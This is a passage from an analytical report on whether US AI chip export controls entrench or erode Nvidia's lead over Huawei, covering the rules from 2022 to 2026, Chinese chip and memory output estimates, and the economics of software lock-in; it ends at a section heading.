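# Do AI chip export controls entrench or erode the lead of incumbent compute ecosystems?

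## The controls and the parts of a compute ecosystem

United States export controls on AI chips require sellers to get a government licence before shipping certain processors, or the machines and memory used to make them, to China and some other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Department of Commerce, writes and enforces the controls. The first took effect in October 2022, and BIS has revised them every year since.

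An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor for the arithmetic of training AI models (building them from data) and of inference (running a finished model to answer users). The American company Nvidia dominates the market for them. Its customers depend on a compute ecosystem, which is a family of chips together with the software, systems, developers and suppliers that make it usable. Nvidia, with the American and allied firms behind it, is the incumbent, meaning the supplier whose ecosystem most users already rely on. Huawei, a Chinese telecoms and electronics company, is its main challenger inside China. Some argue that export controls protect the incumbent by keeping Chinese firms short of good chips, while others argue that they erode its lead by giving those firms a reason to build their own ecosystem. Both camps can be right about different parts of the ecosystem.

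### From chipmaking tools to models

The machines that make chips are the bottom level of a compute ecosystem. Lithography machines print circuit patterns on silicon with light, and finer patterns fit more transistors on a chip. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the newest kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). China cannot buy EUV machines, so its factories use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which can reach fine patterns only by exposing the same layer several times. American and Japanese firms such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron lead in most other chipmaking tools.

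TSMC, a foundry (chip factory) in Taiwan, makes Nvidia's chips. China's leading foundry is SMIC. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025) puts SMIC's limit at the 7-nanometre process node, a manufacturing generation in which smaller numbers mean denser transistors. Nvidia last made an AI chip at that node in 2020. Chinese designers cannot turn to TSMC, because American rules bar them from having advanced AI chips made abroad.

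A fast processor sits idle unless data reaches it fast enough, so makers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all the world's HBM. HBM is scarce in China, and its supply can limit Huawei more than the supply of processors does.

Nvidia leads in the chips themselves, AMD follows, and Google and Amazon design their own. Huawei's Ascend line leads among Chinese designs. The Ascend 910C's specifications come close to those of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, but according to McGuire, researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found that the 910C performed 60 per cent as well.

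Large models need thousands of chips working together, so the connected system is a separate layer of the ecosystem. Nvidia sells racks that join 72 of its leading chips. Huawei joins 384 Ascend 910Cs in its CloudMatrix 384 and has announced a system of 8,192 newer chips, the Atlas 950 SuperPod. Huawei says its strategy is to make up for weaker chips by using more of them. McGuire objects that Huawei cannot make enough chips to build many such systems.

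AI software is built on kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on one type of chip. Engineers usually tune kernels by hand to the chip's memory and circuits, and a poor kernel can waste much of the chip's speed. Nvidia's platform for writing kernels is CUDA, which includes libraries and tools. Huawei's equivalent for its Ascend chips is CANN.

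Most AI developers never write a kernel. They work in a framework, which is a toolkit for describing a model in ordinary code. The most widely used is PyTorch, which Meta created and an independent foundation now runs. When a developer's code multiplies two matrices, PyTorch looks up a kernel for that operation on the chip in use and runs it. It nearly always finds a fast one on an Nvidia chip, but on another maker's chip it may find a slow one, or none, in which case somebody has to write it. So a framework that belongs to no chipmaker can still give Nvidia an advantage, because more fast kernels exist for Nvidia's chips.

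Models are the top layer. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that the United States and China control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind the most advanced systems. American firms such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest models. Chinese firms such as Moonshot and Alibaba lead in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. In July 2026, the British and American governments tested models on a simulated 32-step break-in to a corporate network. Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached 28.5.

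Much of this "American" ecosystem is outside the United States. The US government restricts ASML's and TSMC's sales partly through agreements with allies and partly through the foreign direct product rule, under which it claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology, including nearly every advanced chip.

### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The rules of October 2022 covered high-end chips, chip design software and advanced manufacturing equipment. *Export Control*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, noted that BIS applied a presumption of denial to some exports, meaning it would normally refuse a licence. The chip controls covered Nvidia's A100 and anything better, but applied only to chips that reached the thresholds for both processing speed and the speed of links to other chips. Nvidia promptly cut the A100's link speed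 from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, kept its processing speed the same, and sold the result to China as the A800. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* faulted BIS for relying on link speed and for underestimating what developers could do with large numbers of weaker chips. The equipment controls were meant to keep China from making 14- and 16-nanometre chips or anything more advanced, but in September 2023 Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone appeared with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC.

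BIS closed the link-speed gap in October 2023 with rules that took effect on 17 November. The rules dropped link speed as a test, as Access Partnership's *Access Alert* explained, and added a measure of processing power per unit of chip area. They also covered more manufacturing equipment and more countries. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, with far less processing power but fast memory. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), another think tank, listed access to cloud computing among the unresolved issues, and it stayed unresolved for three years.

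In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) brought high-bandwidth memory (HBM) under control, and the agency added 140 organisations to its Entity List, a register of parties to whom exports need a licence. The memory control covers HBM stacks exported on their own. HBM already built into a chip falls under that chip's rules, which became important a year later.

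The AI Diffusion rule, which the Biden administration published on 15 January 2025, in its last days, was far broader. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have sorted the world into tiers for chip licences and, for the first time, controlled the parameters of the most advanced closed AI models. Industry and allied governments protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

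By then the US government had tightened the controls on China directly. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that exporting the H20 chip to China needed a licence, which stopped sales. It relented that summer, but Beijing then blocked imports of the chip.

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, and AMD its MI325X, in exchange for what the law firm Pillsbury describes as a 25 per cent fee to the government. The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20 and uses a type of memory that China may not buy separately. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned the announcement into law on 15 January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below two ceilings, one on processing performance and one on memory bandwidth. Exporters must certify that the sales will not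 delay American orders, and shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what its maker ships to customers in the United States. An independent laboratory must test the chips in the United States, so H200s from TSMC's factories in Taiwan pass through there on their way to China.

Few H200s reached Chinese buyers. The US government approved ten buyers, but China restricted imports, and around 600,000 H200s piled up in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of the licensed chips to China in the latest quarter and was no longer shipping them.

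In June 2026 the Commerce Department also applied controls to AI models, ordering Anthropic to get licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone.

The newest rule deals with remote access, meaning the use of chips in another country's data centre over a network. BIS had held in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing capacity was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips it could not lawfully buy. BIS filed the new rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November.

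BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips when the sender has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre, anywhere, that gives a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. BIS will review applications case by case. The rule also covers chips already sold. If a data centre later starts to serve such customers on that scale, its owner or operator needs a licence. Data centres that already served them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". Commercial recommender systems, such as those run by online shops and social media companies, are exempt.

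BIS sets the threshold for "significant" in total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the number of bits in each value. An H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit values, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000, so the rule applies from about 760 H200s. BIS adds together data centres that operate as one over a network, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a customer's work between linked sites.

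The same rule makes three other changes. It requires a licence for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on, but it exempts American-owned companies if the exporter reports the shipments. It gives foundries and packaging firms fewer ways to show that an advanced chip they make for an outside designer is not a restricted AI chip. It also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion rule, which was never enforced.

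### What officials wanted, and three different leads

Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, set out the reasoning in September 2022, weeks before the first rules. He said the United States had once aimed to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies but should now keep as large a lead as possible. He also called export controls a "new strategic asset", a phrase that JD Supra's *Export Controls on Chips to China* connects with the October rules. BIS's explanation of the rules referred to advanced military systems. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* said more bluntly that the first aim was to "choke off" China's access to the future of AI.

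The Trump administration kept the military argument and added a commercial one. BIS wrote of maintaining American technological superiority in the January 2026 rule that made H200 sales possible. In its November announcement, BIS (2026) paired the new restriction with a commitment to the worldwide adoption of American technology. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the November rule as a protection for "America's lead in the AI race" (*Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, Select Committee on the CCP, 2026).

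"Lead" here can mean at least three things. The performance lead is the gap between the best chips on each side. McGuire put it at about five times in late 2025, measured by TPP, and expected it to reach seventeen times by the second half of 2027, based on Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans. The output lead is the gap in total computing power produced, which is the number of chips multiplied by the performance of each. A producer whose chips are a fifth as powerful has to make five times as many to match its rival's output, and Huawei makes far fewer than Nvidia. The software lead is Nvidia's position as the supplier whose platform most developers write for. No measure of it is as simple as TPP, which may be one reason it gets less attention in arguments about the controls.

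A single policy can affect these leads in different ways. If Washington blocks H200 sales to China, Chinese engineers who would have written for CUDA have to get their models working on Ascend chips, and each kernel they write or repair makes CANN a little better for the next user. That reduces Nvidia's software lead. The tool and memory controls hold back the factories that make Ascend chips, which protects the performance and output leads. Allowing H200 sales keeps the engineers on CUDA but also gives Chinese AI firms computing power that Chinese factories could not have supplied. The three leads don't measure how much computing power Chinese firms can use, because those firms also buy, rent and smuggle foreign chips.

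### Denial, substitution and the missing comparison

The denial effect is the computing power that a restricted country loses because it cannot buy or make the best chips. The substitution effect is the extra demand, money and effort that the restrictions direct to domestic replacements. The two operate at once, so people can look at the same events and disagree about whether controls are working. Suppose that without controls China would acquire 100 units of computing power in a year, 90 foreign and 10 domestic, and that with controls it acquires 30 foreign and 20 domestic. Denial has worked, because the total has halved. But domestic production has doubled and the domestic share has risen from 10 to 40 per cent, so a Chinese developer now has a much stronger reason to write software for domestic chips. Someone who cares about the size of Chinese AI projects this year will consider the controls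 a success, but someone who cares about which platform Chinese developers will use in 2035 may not.

Outside that example, only the second column is visible, because nobody can observe a China that never faced the controls. McGuire treats Huawei's widening gap with Nvidia as evidence that the controls are working, and the tool restrictions are a plausible cause. But the effect of the controls is the difference between Huawei as it is and Huawei as it would have been without them, and Nvidia might have pulled away anyway. The opposite argument, that Huawei's rise in China shows the controls are backfiring, has the same problem, because Huawei might also have risen without them. It launched its first Ascend 910 in 2019, the year Washington put the company on the Entity List and three years before the chip controls, and Beijing had been financing a national chip industry since at least 2014.

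Comparing the years before and after October 2022 does not isolate the effect of the controls either, because ChatGPT came out the following month and demand for AI chips then surged everywhere, with or without controls.

China's own choices also make the effect of US controls harder to isolate. When the US allowed H200 sales to China in 2026, China restricted the imports, so US policy does not fully explain Nvidia's low sales there that year. But the restrictions may partly be a response to earlier US controls, since a government whose supply has been cut off once has reason to distrust the next offer. McGuire suggests that China's earlier refusal of the H20 was instead a bargaining move to get better chips, which the US then approved.

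## How the controls limit Chinese chip output

American export controls limit Chinese output of AI chips in two ways. Restrictions on chipmaking tools make each Huawei chip less powerful and increase the silicon wasted in making it, while restrictions on memory limit how many chips Huawei can finish. Memory is the tighter limit in 2026, but by about 2028 the chips' weaker performance will probably matter more.

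### From missing lithography machines to smaller chips

A chip's computing power depends largely on how many transistors fit on it. Without EUV machines, SMIC can pack transistors densely only by exposing the same layer of a chip several times. Each extra exposure takes machine time and must line up with the earlier ones, so the factory processes fewer wafers (the silicon discs that are cut into chips) and ruins more of the chips on them.

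SMIC's best process in volume production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to the research institute Epoch AI. TSMC's N3P process, which Nvidia is using for its new Rubin chips, fits about 224 million. The market research firm TrendForce (2025) relayed a claim that N+3 is as dense as TSMC's 6-nanometre process, and a warning that repeated exposure probably lowers its yield and efficiency. Epoch AI expects the twofold gap to last through 2030, because SMIC's next process should add only about 20 per cent to its density and TSMC plans to start 1.6-nanometre production by 2028.

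Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. If defects land at random, with an average of D per square millimetre, the chance that a die (a single piece of silicon) of area A has none is about e^(−DA). Yield therefore falls exponentially as dies get bigger. Epoch AI illustrates this with a Huawei phone processor of 137 square millimetres. If 70 per cent of those work, D is about 0.0026. At that defect rate, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies, which are close to the largest a lithography machine can print, would work.

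This explains why Huawei's chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, uses smaller dies than its best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C. The 910C joins two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the 950 joins two of about 400. At the defect rate in the phone example, the smaller die would raise the yield from about 18 to 35 per cent, and each wafer would give more than three times as many good dies. The 70 per cent yield in that example is an assumption, though, and there is little public evidence on SMIC's real yields. In *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields*, Tom's Hardware covered an early report of a yield of about 20 per cent for the older Ascend 910B, but doubted it because manufacturing at that rate would not make sense.

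The smaller die makes for a weaker chip. The 950 does about half the arithmetic of an H100, while the 910C does about four-fifths on paper. McGuire noticed this decline in Huawei's published plans and suggested that TSMC, rather than SMIC, had made most of the earlier Ascend chips. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) count more than 2.9 million Ascend dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC in breach of the controls, enough for about 1.4 million 910Cs. As that stock runs down, Huawei has to design chips that SMIC can make in quantity.

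### Why memory sets the number of chips

SMIC could make far more Ascend dies than Huawei can use, because Huawei lacks enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to pair with them. Patel and colleagues at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimate SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below to be 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. A single-digit percentage of that capacity would yield more than a million Ascend dies.

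Chinese AI chip production has so far relied on stockpiled high-bandwidth memory (HBM). BIS announced its HBM control on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance from 31 December. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates, by SemiAnalysis's count, and China's total came to about 13 million. Huawei's 910C uses eight stacks, so the total was enough for about 1.6 million of those chips. Much of the stockpile went into chips in 2025, and Epoch AI expects the rest to run out in 2026.

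Chinese memory makers can't yet fill the gap. *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* (The Information) reports that CXMT, the largest of them, has started making small quantities of HBM3E, a recent generation of HBM. Mass production might follow in 2027, according to *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* (Tom's Hardware). In *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, Downing (2026) wrote on 25 November that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the source.

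Rising prices suggest the shortage is severe. A Shenzhen broker cited in Stan's *HBM smuggling* (2026) said the price of a unit of HBM3E in China had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. One anonymous broker is weak evidence, but chip prices have also risen. *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that Huawei raised the price of its 950DT by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255).

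Huawei responded by splitting the Ascend 950 into two products that share the same processor dies. The 950PR probably uses something close to LPDDR, the cheaper and slower memory found in phones, and moves 1.6 terabytes a second. The 950DT uses HBM and moves 4 terabytes a second. The two products are meant for different stages of answering a question. In prefill, the model first processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In decode, it then writes the answer piece by piece and has to read its parameters from memory again for each piece. Slow memory does much less harm in prefill, so Huawei sells the 950PR for that stage and saves its HBM for the 950DT.

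### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's production from the number of chips each source of memory can support. It converts the chips into H100-equivalents by dividing their speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100. For the 910C, which has no 8-bit mode, it uses 16-bit speeds. A 950 counts as about 0.5 H100s and a 910C as about 0.8, which gives the following breakdown.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100-equivalents (approx.) |
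|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

By the same method, Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. It will make 3.9 times as many chips as Huawei, and its average chip will be about 6.6 times as powerful (3.9 H100s against 0.59). Nvidia's total output of computing power will therefore be about 26 times Huawei's, which puts Huawei's at 3.8 per cent of Nvidia's. Within Epoch AI's uncertainty range, that share could be as high as 6 per cent. These figures use the chips' speeds on paper, and Huawei's less mature software probably makes its real share lower.

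The estimate is weakest on the 950DT. According to an investment note summarised in *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (2026), on the Chinese financial news site 中财网, volume supply will begin only at the very end of 2026 or early in 2027 because of limited capacity rather than weak demand. If none of the 320,000 in the estimate shipped in 2026, Huawei's output would fall to about 720,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.1 per cent of Nvidia's.

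Patel and colleagues come closest to estimating how much of the gap the controls caused. They calculated in September 2025 that with unlimited HBM, Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. On paper, that would be about 4 million H100-equivalents, or 17 per cent of Nvidia's output instead of 4 per cent. This probably overstates the effect of the memory control, because HBM is now scarce everywhere. Nvidia takes about half the world's supply and is still cutting the memory on its next flagship chip. Even without the control, Huawei would have had to outbid other buyers for HBM.

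The same SemiAnalysis team forecast that Huawei would make only 250,000 to 300,000 chips in 2026 with CXMT's memory. That is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips with CXMT's memory, though the 950DT in Epoch AI's count needs less memory than a 910C. The two totals differ so much because Epoch AI also counts chips made with leftover foreign memory and the 950PR, a kind of chip the SemiAnalysis team had dismissed as unsuitable for leading models.

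### If foreign memory runs out

Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make about 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, or half a per cent of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI projects that Huawei could make about 1 million a year by 2028, when Nvidia would be making nearly 100 million. For that, CXMT would have to increase its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. Huawei's share of that memory would fall from 75 to 65 per cent as Cambricon, Alibaba and other Chinese designers compete for it. Epoch AI also assumes that nothing else, such as packaging, limits output first.

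The 1 per cent figure may understate what China could make by itself, because it leaves out the 950PR, whose memory may well be Chinese. Adding those chips would bring the 2026 figure to about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.2 per cent of Nvidia's output. Huawei plans no other chip of that type up to 2029, but it could add one if HBM stayed scarce.

Epoch AI's comparison of 2026 and 2028 separates how much memory each company has from how much computing power it gets out of that memory. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei, and its chips have 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, so its total computing power is nearly 200 times as large. In 2028 the memory gap shrinks to 11 times because CXMT expands and spoils fewer stacks. But Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte grows to 9 times, so the total gap is still about 100 times. The bottleneck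 moves from memory supply to chip performance, so the lithography controls will matter more and the memory control less.

The memory control may weaken faster than that. When the SemiAnalysis team wrote, BIS had not put CXMT on its Entity List, and the company had stocked up on foreign tools in 2024. Wang (2026), in *CXMT cashes in on the DRAM shortage*, points out that the worldwide memory shortage that makes HBM so expensive for Huawei has also sharply raised CXMT's profits, giving it more money to expand into HBM.

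Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2030 output in a deliberately optimistic case, in which China devotes 18 times as many wafers to HBM as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, which is 12 to 18 per cent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. The estimate is rough because Huawei has published no specifications for its 2030 chip. If it is right, Nvidia would still be far ahead, but Huawei alone could make at least half as much computing power in 2030 as Nvidia makes in 2026. Whether that counts as a success for the controls depends on whether the aim is to stay ahead of China or to keep its computing power below some absolute level.

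### The forecast of December 2025

McGuire compared Huawei with Nvidia a year earlier, and most of the forecast has held up. For 2026, McGuire expected Huawei to make 1 million chips in the median case, half of them 910Cs and half 950s, and 2 million in the high case, while Nvidia would make 6.75 million. In the high case, Huawei's computing power would be 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. In the median case, its share would fall from below 3 per cent to 1 per cent over the same period.

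Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million chips is halfway between the two cases, and its share of just under 4 per cent matches the high case. McGuire's forecast for 2025 was too low. Its median was 400,000 chips, with 800,000 as a deliberately aggressive alternative, and SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI now both estimate that the real number was about 800,000. Stockpiled foreign parts account for much of the difference. McGuire also blamed Huawei's trouble mainly on SMIC's factories, whereas the later evidence points to memory.

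The forecast compared only Huawei and Nvidia. McGuire estimates that a good year for Cambricon would add about 12 per cent to Huawei's total, while Google's own chips would add 34 per cent to Nvidia's, so counting more companies would widen the gap.

McGuire expected the performance gap to reach seventeen times in 2027 because Huawei had scheduled the Ascend 960 for the end of that year. Huawei now plans to release the 960DT, with 288 gigabytes of memory, in the first quarter, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). It should do arithmetic twice as fast as a 950, which would narrow the gap with Nvidia's Rubin to about nine times.

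That would narrow the performance lead without doing much for total output. A 960DT needs three times as much memory as the 96-gigabyte 950DT that Epoch AI expects in 2026, but does only twice the arithmetic. As long as memory is the limit, every gigabyte Huawei moves to the new chip produces a third less computing power. According to the report that Stan relays, Huawei has told some customers that the 960DT will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some of them to find it themselves. American rules bar both firms from selling that memory to China.

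### What could change the result

Huawei compensates for weak chips mainly by connecting more of them. In Nvidia's 72-chip rack, all the chips can send data at their full speed of 0.9 terabytes a second at the same time. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 does the same for 384 chips at 0.4 terabytes a second each. The 8,192-chip Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due at the end of 2026, cannot keep every chip sending at full speed at once. It joins 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods through another layer of switches, so data travelling between distant chips passes through shared links that may be congested. Huawei advertises 2 terabytes a second per chip, but that probably counts both directions, so Epoch AI estimates about 1 each way. This is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network, and Huawei has not published figures showing how quickly data crosses it.

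Such a system suits mixture-of-experts models well. These models consist of many sub-networks and send each piece of text to only a few of them. When one is spread over thousands of chips, the chips exchange huge numbers of tiny messages. Huawei says 96 per cent of these are two bytes long, so narrow links do little harm. SuperPoDs could therefore help a few Chinese companies run or train very large models from 2027, but they don't add to the supply of chips. Every Ascend 950 in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate would together fill only about 130 SuperPoDs. Even in the high case, McGuire expected Huawei to be able to build only about 600 by 2027, against almost 300,000 comparable Nvidia racks.

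Huawei trails Nvidia by less in memory bandwidth than in arithmetic. Nvidia's B300 does nearly seven times as much arithmetic as Huawei's 950DT but moves data from memory only twice as fast, because arithmetic speed improves faster than bandwidth. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the 16-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while memory bandwidth took about 3.4 years to double. At those rates, a company four years behind would trail sevenfold in arithmetic and a little more than twofold in bandwidth, which is almost exactly Huawei's position.

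Decode depends most on memory bandwidth, so Chinese firms are less short of what they need to answer users than the H100-equivalent figures imply, though the difference is modest. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei uses only Chinese HBM, its output measured by bandwidth instead of arithmetic will be 1.4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2 per cent in 2028. Epoch AI also suggested that the 950DT might match the B300 in bandwidth per dollar, assuming a price of $20,000. At the September price of over $37,000, the 950DT provides only about half as much bandwidth per dollar as the B300.

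Huawei is also working on memory. *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in February 2027 the company will present an HBM design with a connection to the processor twice as wide as that of HBM4, the current standard. The wider connection would speed up each chip, but it would raise chip output only if somebody could manufacture the memory in volume, and nobody has said who will.

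For the years after 2030, Huawei plans to rely on LogicFolding, its technique for stacking layers of processor circuits. Stacking lets Huawei exceed the density limit it faces without EUV lithography, and most of the bonding machines it needs fall outside the export controls. Huawei has already stacked part of a phone chip in two layers and reports a 54 per cent gain in density. It aims to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031.

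Large AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips. When a factory bonds two wafers face to face, it can't remove the bad dies first, so a pair works only if both dies happen to be good. In Epoch AI's example, about half the pairs of phone dies would be good, but only about 1 per cent of the pairs of 800-square-millimetre dies. Two stacked layers also produce more heat in the same area. Huawei has scheduled its first stacked Ascend for 2030, and Nvidia plans to stack much denser circuits in 2028. LogicFolding could slow the growth of the performance gap in the early 2030s, but not sooner, if Huawei keeps the dies small or cuts the defect rate sharply.

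A working Chinese EUV machine would change more, because it would remove the original constraint. China has a prototype, which former ASML engineers finished in early 2025 by copying ASML's machines, according to a December 2025 Reuters investigation carried by Daily Sabah. It could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip when Reuters reported on it. According to TechSpot, the government wants working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. One obstacle is that Chinese firms have struggled to reproduce the precision mirrors and lenses that the German company Zeiss supplies to ASML, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China's Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine*.

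A first working chip is also a long way from a factory that turns out thousands of wafers a day. In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source that it says has 90 per cent domestic parts, and promised a commercial version within three to five years. South Korean specialists interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) saw political signalling in such announcements, and experts doubted that China could build a viable EUV machine within ten years.

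China started producing its own immersion DUV machines only in 2026, although the technology is older and SMIC already uses it for its finest layers. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) describes their commercial use as limited. The leading model depends on Zeiss lenses, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026). These machines would protect SMIC if ASML stopped selling DUV equipment to China, but they would not let SMIC print denser chips.

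CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* accepts that the tool controls have held China to about 7 nanometres, but warns that any advantage may be short-lived because the controls have spurred Chinese firms to innovate. On the hardware evidence, the advantage would last into the 2030s in lithography but could last only two or three more years in memory.

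## Why users stay with Nvidia's software

Firms outside China are free to buy AMD's chips but mostly buy Nvidia's, and chip shortages can't explain why. Nvidia's chips may be better. Or switching may be too hard, because a firm would lose the use of its existing code and of everything other people write for CUDA. Which reason matters more affects what export controls can do. If chip quality explains most of Nvidia's position, Chinese users will leave when they can buy only weaker Nvidia chips and return when good ones go back on sale. If the difficulty of switching explains most of it, they will put up with weaker chips for a long time, but may not come back once something forces them out.

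### The economics of lock-in

A network effect is the gain each user gets from others using the same product. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) gives the most a buyer will pay as r + v(y), where r is the buyer's basic interest in the product and v(y) is the extra value of belonging to a network that the buyer expects to have y users. The extra value rises with y, but more and more slowly.

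CUDA has an indirect network effect, which works through software. A telephone has a direct one, because it is worth more when more people have one. CUDA is more like a personal computer, which is worth more when many people own the same kind because more programmers then write for it. A laboratory in Texas gains nothing directly when a bank in London buys Nvidia chips, but both gain if the extra demand leads somebody to write another fast kernel.

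Buyers have to guess the size of a network before they join it, so the same costs and tastes can produce several different outcomes. If buyers expect one seller to dominate, they will pay more for its product, which leads it to dominate. Katz and Shapiro also found that a firm with a large network usually opposes making rival products work with its own, even when buyers as a whole would gain, while a firm with a small network tends to favour it.

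*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) describes the best-known case of lock-in. In 1873 Remington began making typewriters with a layout close to QWERTY, which helped keep the type bars from jamming. Only about 5,000 of these machines existed by 1880, and engineers soon found designs that could not jam. But touch typing, which appeared late in the 1880s, used QWERTY from the start. Employers bought the machines that typists knew, and typists learned the layout that most machines had. Changing a machine's keys cost much less than retraining a typist, so rival manufacturers adopted QWERTY. AMD has similarly made its own platform, ROCm, mimic much of Nvidia's CUDA so that programmers have less to relearn.

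*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models this kind of process. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order. Half naturally prefer technology A and half prefer B, and each technology improves as more people adopt it. Sooner or later, a run of similar buyers gives one technology a lead large enough to outweigh the other group's preference, and every later buyer picks it. Arthur concluded that the winner need not be the better technology and that ordinary taxes or subsidies cannot easily dislodge it. An export ban is stronger than a tax because it removes the leading technology from some buyers' choices.

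A later survey, Farrell and Klemperer's *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007), separated switching costs, which come from a user's own past purchases, from network effects, which come from other people's choices. CUDA involves both, because a firm would have to rewrite its own CUDA code to switch, and it also relies on kernels written by others. Farrell and Klemperer argued that markets with incompatible products tend to tip towards a single one, and that newcomers then struggle to enter. But they added that lock-in is seldom absolute. An entrant can often win new customers, who have no past purchases to abandon, and users who can run two systems at once weaken the network effect.

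The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think inferior standards rarely persist. They point out that typewriter makers competed hard and held typing contests, so QWERTY probably suited the people who used it. They also found that the software products reviewers rate highest tend to win, and that prices do not generally rise afterward. In their view, owners and contracts can solve many of the problems that network theory describes. Some later work supports them. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) judged the layout to be about the best solution its designers could have found to the problem they faced in 1873. In 2009 Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran laboratory markets and saw no group stay with an inferior product, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021).

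Farrell and Klemperer doubted that QWERTY survived on merit. It is used with only small changes in many languages with different spelling patterns, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if it were the best layout for all of them. They also conceded that case studies had not settled whether markets lock in inferior products. Nvidia is hard to use as evidence for either side because its product is not inferior in most of the world. Export controls make it inferior in one country, which comes closer to testing whether users stay with an inferior product.

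### A worked example

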